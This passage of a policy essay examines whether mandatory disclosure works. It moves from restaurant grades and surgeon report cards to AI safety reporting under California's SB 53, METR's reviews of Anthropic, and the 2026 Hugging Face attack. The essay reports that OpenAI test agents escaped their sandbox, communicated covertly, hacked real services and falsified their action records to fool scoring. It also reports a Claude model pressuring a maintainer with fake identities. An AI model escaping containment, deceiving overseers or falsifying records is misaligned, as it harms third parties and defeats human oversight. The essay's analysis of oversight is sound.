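(−0.19 − (−0.05)) − (0.08 − (−0.05)) = −0.27

The grades now seem to have cut food poisoning by almost a quarter. Fixing this flaw alone reduced the estimated effect by a third or more in the original comparison with all of California. The effect disappeared in a comparison with a region that had also had the outbreak.

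Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that food poisoning fell in Los Angeles relative to northern and central California. They accepted that it fell no more than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have helped there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the supposed effect appeared across all of Southern California, more than 55,000 square miles, within the first three months. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited only once or twice a year, so the outbreak is a much more believable explanation.

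This doesn't show that the grades failed, because Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and a single outbreak can change the total a lot. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues say that better research designs could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which may well be right.

New York City introduced letter grades for restaurants in 2010. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that over the next five years salmonella infections fell 5.3 percent a year in the city relative to the rest of the state. But when the surrounding counties were analyzed separately, infections there had fallen 7.5 percent a year, almost as fast as the 8.8 percent in the city. This could be because commuters ate in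 cleaner city restaurants, or because something else changed across the whole area. The city also changed its inspection schedule and made fines more likely, so the grades may not have caused the whole decline even within the city.

The evidence that diners respond to simple warnings is better. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco's restaurant inspection scores on the review site Yelp. Posting the scores reduced users' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, relative to restaurants with higher scores. Adding a plain alert to the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by another 9 percent. A restaurant that received an alert was also less likely to get a second one, as Craswell's theory would predict.

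Simple grades still depend on the people who give them. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among New York's inspectors.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so surgeons who took hard cases would not look worse than they were. Several early studies credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care.

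Those studies counted only patients who had the operation. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why that could mislead. Surgeons can see signs of illness that the state's data don't capture, so they can improve their adjusted rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Weaker surgeons also have reason to prefer healthy patients because skill probably matters less in easy cases. And since many surgeons operate on few patients, a couple of unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, while a couple of lucky survivals help it much less.

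Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty have a 1 percent risk of dying in surgery, and 20 have a 15 percent risk, which the state's adjustment doesn't capture. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8 percent. If she turns away ten of the sickest, she can expect 2.3 deaths among 90 patients, and her published rate falls to 2.6 percent. But if each patient she turns away has a 25 percent risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 4.8.

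To find out whether this was happening, Dranove and colleagues followed elderly heart attack patients across the country from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. A heart attack almost always puts the patient in a hospital, so report cards should not affect who is in the group.

In the two states with report cards, hospitals performed more bypass operations but shifted them toward healthier patients. The cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals. But overall, costs rose and patients' health outcomes got worse, especially among the sickest. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the study, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that did not count toward the report cards.

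Doctors described the same behavior. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for a severely ill patient.

Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run, so care may have improved later. Private report cards give doctors less reason to improve, though they might seem safer. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) cites research that found both patient selection and better care when scores were public.

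A published score can therefore change which cases people take on as well as how well they handle them. Similarly, if a bad result would be embarrassing, an AI developer has a reason to skip the tests for dangerous abilities most likely to produce one, or to test less thoroughly. Dranove and colleagues accounted for surgeons' choice of patients by counting every heart attack patient, including those who never had surgery. A regulator could likewise decide in advance which models and abilities a developer must test, and require it to report any tests it skipped.

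### Food labels and three gaps

Advocates of AI transparency often call for "nutrition facts" for AI. Shen and colleagues, who study rules on AI training data, think the history of food labels should worry those advocates. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food in 1994, 48 percent of the products had the wrong vitamin A and C content on their labels. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which also oversees food labels, later abandoned random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

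Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a misleading food label. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which makes pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over a drink that contained very little pomegranate. At the time, POM was also fighting regulators over claims that its juice prevented disease.

Even an accurate label can leave people worse off. When US law added sesame to the allergens that food companies must label, more products began to list it. Shen and colleagues note that companies are less likely to be penalized for reporting too much sesame than too little. Some bakers added sesame to their bread because that was easier than keeping out all traces of it. As a result, people with sesame allergies had fewer foods they could eat, even though the labels were clearer.

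Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in disclosure policy, using AB 2013, a California law on AI training data, as a main example. The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what would achieve its aim. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs a yes or no answer about that book, but the law requires only a summary of the data. After industry objections, the legislature weakened "a description" to "a high-level summary."

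The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone enforces. AB 2013 doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcement. Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to enforce it under a general business law, with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. A developer that describes its data candidly may give copyright owners evidence for much larger claims. It is therefore cheaper to be vague, and several developers' first summaries were vague.

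The "impact gap" is the difference between what firms disclose and what changes as a result. Developers train most leading models on as much of the internet as they can collect. A customer who objects may have no good alternative, even if every developer describes its data perfectly.

### Which objections still apply to an expert regulator?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaints about readers mostly don't apply to officials with the right training. Reading reports is part of their job, and there are so few frontier developers that a small team could read everything they file. Officials may find a long report more useful than a letter grade, because a specialist can judge whether a test was hard enough to be informative. They also don't need a competing product to switch to if the law lets them order changes.

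But expertise can't make up for missing information. If the law requires the wrong information, or the developer leaves out the most worrying test, even a careful reader can miss the danger. An expert is more likely to notice that a test is missing, but needs the power to demand the result.

The enforcement gap also remains. The two food agencies employ many scientists but found it too expensive to check more than a small share of labels. Shen and colleagues add that government agencies have few or no AI experts. That underestimates the federal center that tests frontier models, but it may well be true of a state emergency office that receives confidential summaries.

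The criticism of lawmakers also still holds. A legislature can require reports, take credit for acting, and leave officials without the money or authority to respond to what they read.

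## Who reads reports on AI models, and what have they done with them?

Hardly anyone who reads an AI developer's reports has the important facts, the ability to judge them and the power to act on them. California's emergency office receives confidential reports but can't fine anyone. Attorneys general can sue, but when a group of them wrote to OpenAI in August 2026, they cited press coverage. METR, a nonprofit, has read the reports most closely so far, but it sees confidential material only because the companies agree to show it.

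| Reader | What it receives | Can it judge the contents? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | To some extent | Pass incident reports to other agencies |
| EU AI Office | Notifications, frameworks and model reports | Yes | Demand documents, test models, restrict them, seek fines |
| National testing institutes | The models themselves, by agreement | Yes | Publish results and advise governments |
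| Attorneys general | Public reports, and in Illinois incident reports | With outside help | Sue |
| Legislators | Public reports and some incident reports | With outside help | Hold hearings and pass laws |
| Researchers and watchdogs | Public reports, sometimes confidential ones | Often | Publish and complain |
| Investors | Securities filings | Better on money than on safety tests | Sell, vote or sue |
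| Insurers | Whatever an applicant gives them | Poorly, with few past losses to study | Raise prices or refuse cover |
| Customers | Public reports | Some large ones can | Buy elsewhere |
| Rivals | Public reports | Better than anyone | Copy good practices, or exploit the information |
| Employees | Internal documents and rivals' public reports | Yes | Object, leave or go to the authorities |

### Government offices

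The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties, so the office's main option when it receives a worrying report is to tell someone else. From January 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing what developers have told it. The office has hired at least one person who knows the subject, Michael Chen, who helped write a long report on how to carry out SB 53.

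The EU AI Office is better equipped. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them do other work, such as promoting AI in European industry. It also receives fuller reports than any American state and can order changes. But its dealings with developers are mostly confidential, so a report could lead a company to fix something without the public hearing of it.

Testing institutes depend less on what developers write. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had over 100 technical staff in 2025, runs its own tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account. The institute published an incident report, and Anthropic said it would examine the transcripts. But the institute can't force a company to hand over a model.

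### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first test of SB 53 may have come from a reader with no official role, a watchdog group called the Midas Project. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project compared the release with the framework and alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules, and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

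The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI answered that they are needed only when a model with high cybersecurity risk also has "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

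The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it has no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

Outsiders can't settle the question of autonomy from the published documents. The complaint about timing seems stronger, because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework and OpenAI could have fixed the ambiguous passage before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

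California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint. SB 53 did at least give the Midas Project something to compare. Before the law took effect in January 2026, breaking a voluntary framework would have been embarrassing but would not have violated SB 53.

Attorneys general elsewhere have acted without reports of this kind. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings, but it focuses on harm to children. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office,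 2026) cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware. Most states have no frontier reporting law, so their attorneys general have to start with what journalists uncover.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes long risk reports under its own safety policy, while the state laws require only summaries. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August is 186 pages long and covers February to July, including models the company had not released. A security specialist's blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the main changes. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automatic filters for chemical and biological misuse.

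METR reviewed a fuller, internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. Anthropic had argued, among other things, that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR agreed mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

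This disagreement matters more than the shared verdict, because the next model will be more capable. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are weak, the verdict may no longer hold within months. Good monitoring could keep the risk low for longer, but METR came to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested after it read examples in the confidential version that Anthropic had left out of the public one. A careful outsider who read all 186 public pages would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

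In a review published in May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support that conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR based its own view on other evidence, including its tests of the model and the fact that, since the model's release, nobody had reported it automating a whole field.

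Anthropic has revised its reports after outside reviews. METR examined the February 11 version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then on March 3 received a revised version that it expected the public text to follow. A better report makes later readers' work easier, but it doesn't necessarily make the company safer.

While preparing records for an outside reader, Anthropic also found an incident it had missed. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later came across an overlooked set of transcripts while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it before METR had read the material. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million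 transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is one of the few documented cases in which a developer acted differently because someone was going to read its records.

### More access, but less evidence for the public

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

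A larger study followed in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

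METR measured progress with an index that combines benchmark scores. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the historical figures for Anthropic were too low. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

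The public can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also left different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version described research as faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less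 than two" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, which call for different levels of concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR clearly learned more from confidential access than it could have from public reports. But the public got METR's conclusion without most of the evidence, so it had to trust METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.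 An inspector with a legal right of entry would not face that risk.

Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in giving METR confidential access for a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. So confidential access doesn't always leave the public knowing so little. Information on how to train a better model is probably worth more to a rival than information on how a company monitors its agents.

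### Legislators who want to see the evidence

British members of Parliament have tried to get more disclosure. In a September letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked the government which rules required companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and whether those rules were adequate. Another committee invited four developers to an October hearing. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

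On November 27 that committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November study and requested the full text. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

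Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked to receive the report in confidence by December 11. He argued that the reasons for not publishing it did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. That seems right, although politicians do leak, and the committee would need technical advisers to make sense of the data. White had also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings and considered them serious. The committee was therefore trying to examine a risk that Anthropic itself acknowledged, but could not see the evidence without the company's consent.

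SB 53 would solve only part of this problem in California. The emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, but a finding that research has sped up does not count as an incident.

### Watchdogs and rankings

Public documents have been useful to people who compare them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, has criticized Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he says is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Amodei's public reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better.

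Calvin got a serious answer from a chief executive, which few readers of corporate reports can expect, but he did not get a stronger framework. If his criticism is right, the law allows a company to publish detailed risk reports voluntarily while keeping the promises that a state could enforce much looser.

Researchers also use public information to rank developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, partly because the researchers had raised their standards and added companies. Scores in the 2025 edition ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which doesn't build frontier models and so may have less to lose by publishing. Developers were particularly secretive about training data and training compute.

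The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has a panel of experts grade AI companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than today's. Both rankings appeared before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for judging the law. The pollution studies suggest that a ranking could influence companies, because managers dislike learning that they are near the bottom.

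### What Anthropic now has to tell investors

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 gave it new readers. Its prospectus had to describe the main risks to its business, and as a listed company it now has to file regular reports with the SEC. The usual legal test for disclosure is whether a fact is "material," meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Safety problems can pass that test, since a dangerous flaw might lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to withdraw a model. But the test is meant to protect shareholders, not the other people a catastrophe would harm. Securities law also doesn't generally require companies to disclose the results of dangerous-capability tests. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to promptly disclose serious cyberattacks, but it wrote the rule for attacks that harm a company's own systems or data,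 so the rule fits poorly when a company's model breaks into someone else's.

The larger change may be to documents that Anthropic already publishes. Investors in a listed company can sue over misleading public statements that affected the share price, including statements outside its SEC filings, so an exaggerated claim about monitoring could now be expensive. But on a cautious lawyer's advice, the company might make the claim vaguer instead of improving the monitoring, and courts often treat general promises about safety as too vague to sue over.

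The mine-safety study gives some reason for hope, since fund managers reacted to facts in a securities filing that were already public elsewhere. But fund managers know what an imminent danger order means, and it is much harder to value a share after reading that severe misalignment is "somewhat unlikely."

### Insurers, customers, rivals and employees

Insurers have money at stake and are used to asking difficult questions, but they have no need to read safety reports if they exclude AI from their coverage altogether. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

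Customers mostly care how well a model works for them, though large ones could demand safety commitments in their contracts. There is little public evidence that any customer has dropped a developer because of a catastrophic-risk report.

Rivals read the reports closely, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding evidence from everyone else. Rivals could also learn from each other's safety practices. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei calls this a "race to the top," in which a leading company shows that it can work responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. But Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker framework for legal compliance, and rivals can copy that just as easily.

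Employees often know more than any report contains, but a public framework still lets them compare what the company promised with what they see at work. They may be the only readers who could notice that a report leaves out the most worrying test, and SB 53 protects some of those who report a danger. Experts also move between these groups. One of Chen's co-authors has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the same project has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but regulators and watchdogs can lose their best readers to the companies whose reports they review.

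### Can reports lead to better laws later?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment report that Chen worked on, defends SB 53 mainly as a way for lawmakers to learn. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues write that if lawmakers regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 trusts them to choose their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and is supposed to let government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then write better rules.

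On this view, SB 53 could be worthwhile even if no developer changes its conduct this year. New York and Illinois have already copied much of the law, but that doesn't yet prove this view, because they did so before anyone could have learned much from its reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also concede that the law is only a first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

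Stanford Law School's January 2026 commentary, *California's Disclosure Gambit*, argues that SB 53 should make companies prove that their safety practices work, not just describe them. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or require particular tests, and a developer may release a model that fails the developer's own tests. Injured people can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on an attorney general with hundreds of other priorities. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation may not deter such rich companies. The commentary suggests that a similar law would have created an appearance of oversight at Chernobyl without preventing the explosion.

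The commentary overstates part of its case by citing the 2008 crash, which financial disclosure didn't prevent, and obesity, which food labels haven't solved. A policy can help without solving the whole problem, as the workplace and water studies show. The commentary also gives little weight to the developer's duty to follow the framework it publishes. That duty made the complaint against OpenAI possible.

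But METR's October review supports its main point. Anthropic had described its monitoring at length, and METR, an experienced reader with access to more examples, thought the monitoring was weaker than it looked. The review also supports the Carnegie case, because METR found the weakness in a document Anthropic had written. This suggests that a well-placed reader can learn something important from developers' reports. METR had its access by agreement, and lawmakers who want to learn from such documents will need to give their own experts a right to see them.

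## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about incident reporting?

Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face just over six months after California developers became required to report critical safety incidents. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to carry it out. A state official later said that OpenAI did not have to report it. The public still learned of the attack, first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI.

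### How the attack became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not yet know which model the system used. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

On July 19 a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI (2026) published a first account on July 21. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the agents had searched for the answers to the test. A week later OpenAI added that one of the models was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

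Two much fuller accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced the trouble back to training runs in May. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave the results of an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said in its first account that they were after the solutions.

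Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI then reported that, in a single evaluation, Britain's AI Security Institute had counted 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest another company's models.

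### Was it a "critical safety incident"?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

None of these fits the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A developer can evidently lose control of hundreds of agents without the event legally counting as a "loss of control" incident.

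The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it requires no injury. It applies only if the model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that each condition was open to argument, so it was doubtful that the law covered the event.

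They thought the agents' behavior might count as deception, since the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve a task, and nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that they had. The agents did extensive research on how to falsify or delete the records of their actions, because they believed the scoring software would check those records. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all small in scale. OpenAI could still argue that scoring software is not part of its "controls or monitoring," but that argument seems weak because staff investigating an incident rely on the same records.

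The condition about evaluations looks easier to meet than some press coverage suggested. The law excludes deception during an evaluation only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and that as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company. The agents had also begun exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, during training rather than during an evaluation.

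Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic-risk condition the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and the harm from this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A reasonable counterargument is that SB 53's list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control, and the agents did both on a small scale. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The baseline remains unclear, since an incident may reveal an existing risk without increasing it.

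Because a company has to report only if all three conditions are met, it can easily decide against reporting. Suppose its lawyer estimates a 70 percent chance that a court would find the first condition met, an 80 percent chance for the second if the first is met, and a 40 percent chance for the third if the first two are met. The chance that the company has to report is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 22 percent, even though the first two conditions are probably both met.

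California officials also concluded the incident was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The investigators' evidence about falsified records, published 16 days after the hearing, has since strengthened the case for deception.

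His view does not bind the courts or the attorney general, but the next developer that loses control of its agents can cite it as a reason not to report. The New York and Illinois laws will not close this gap in January, because they copy the definition.

### What a report would have added

If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to send California a short confidential report. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. OpenAI published more than that one day after connecting its agents to the attack, so the law would have added almost nothing to what the public knew about the attack.

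A broader law might have helped with the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent's message-board activity and cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. It fixed several weaknesses and erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt the affected service. But the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what the messages meant. Evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again.

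The table shows when a report would have been due if a law had covered each of these events. It uses California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline that will apply in New York and Illinois.

| What OpenAI noticed | When | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Late May | By mid-June | By early June |
| Outage caused by agents | July 5 | July 20 | July 8 |
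| Link to the Hugging Face attack | July 20 | August 4 | July 23 |

The agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 11. A report on what the team saw in late May would have reached officials weeks before the attack under either deadline. A report on the outage would have reached them three days before the attack began under the shorter deadline, but nine days after it began under California's.

Officials might well have done nothing with such a report, given that OpenAI's own leaders had missed the significance of the incident. The main benefit could have come from writing the report, because somebody would have had to establish what the agents had done and whether it had happened before. Anthropic's staff similarly found an overlooked incident while assembling records for METR. For this to work, the duty to report has to depend on plain facts, such as an agent reaching the internet without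 permission, because a duty that depends on staff recognizing a danger will fail when they don't recognize it.

### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

The outside investigation drew on far more than any incident report would contain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. When they complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. They had far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

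OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation of the incident and planned response. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

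These terms suited a study of how the agents behaved but left out most of what a regulator would want to know about the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when, and that the report barely covered the company's organizational failures.

OpenAI's own report fills part of that gap. The company had software that monitors its agents' reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also acknowledges that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts like these, but it could have left out worse ones. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

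OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They say this worry influenced their drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

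At least one other incident became public only through the press. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

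If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. Many of the others may have been minor. In July, OpenAI said its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. But outsiders can't judge this, because they don't know what the undisclosed incidents were. Investigators working for Bonta, the California Attorney General, apparently can't either. He accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

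OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's statement also lists its published reports, notices to affected organizations and stronger safeguards. The statement doesn't explain the difference between 27 and 80.

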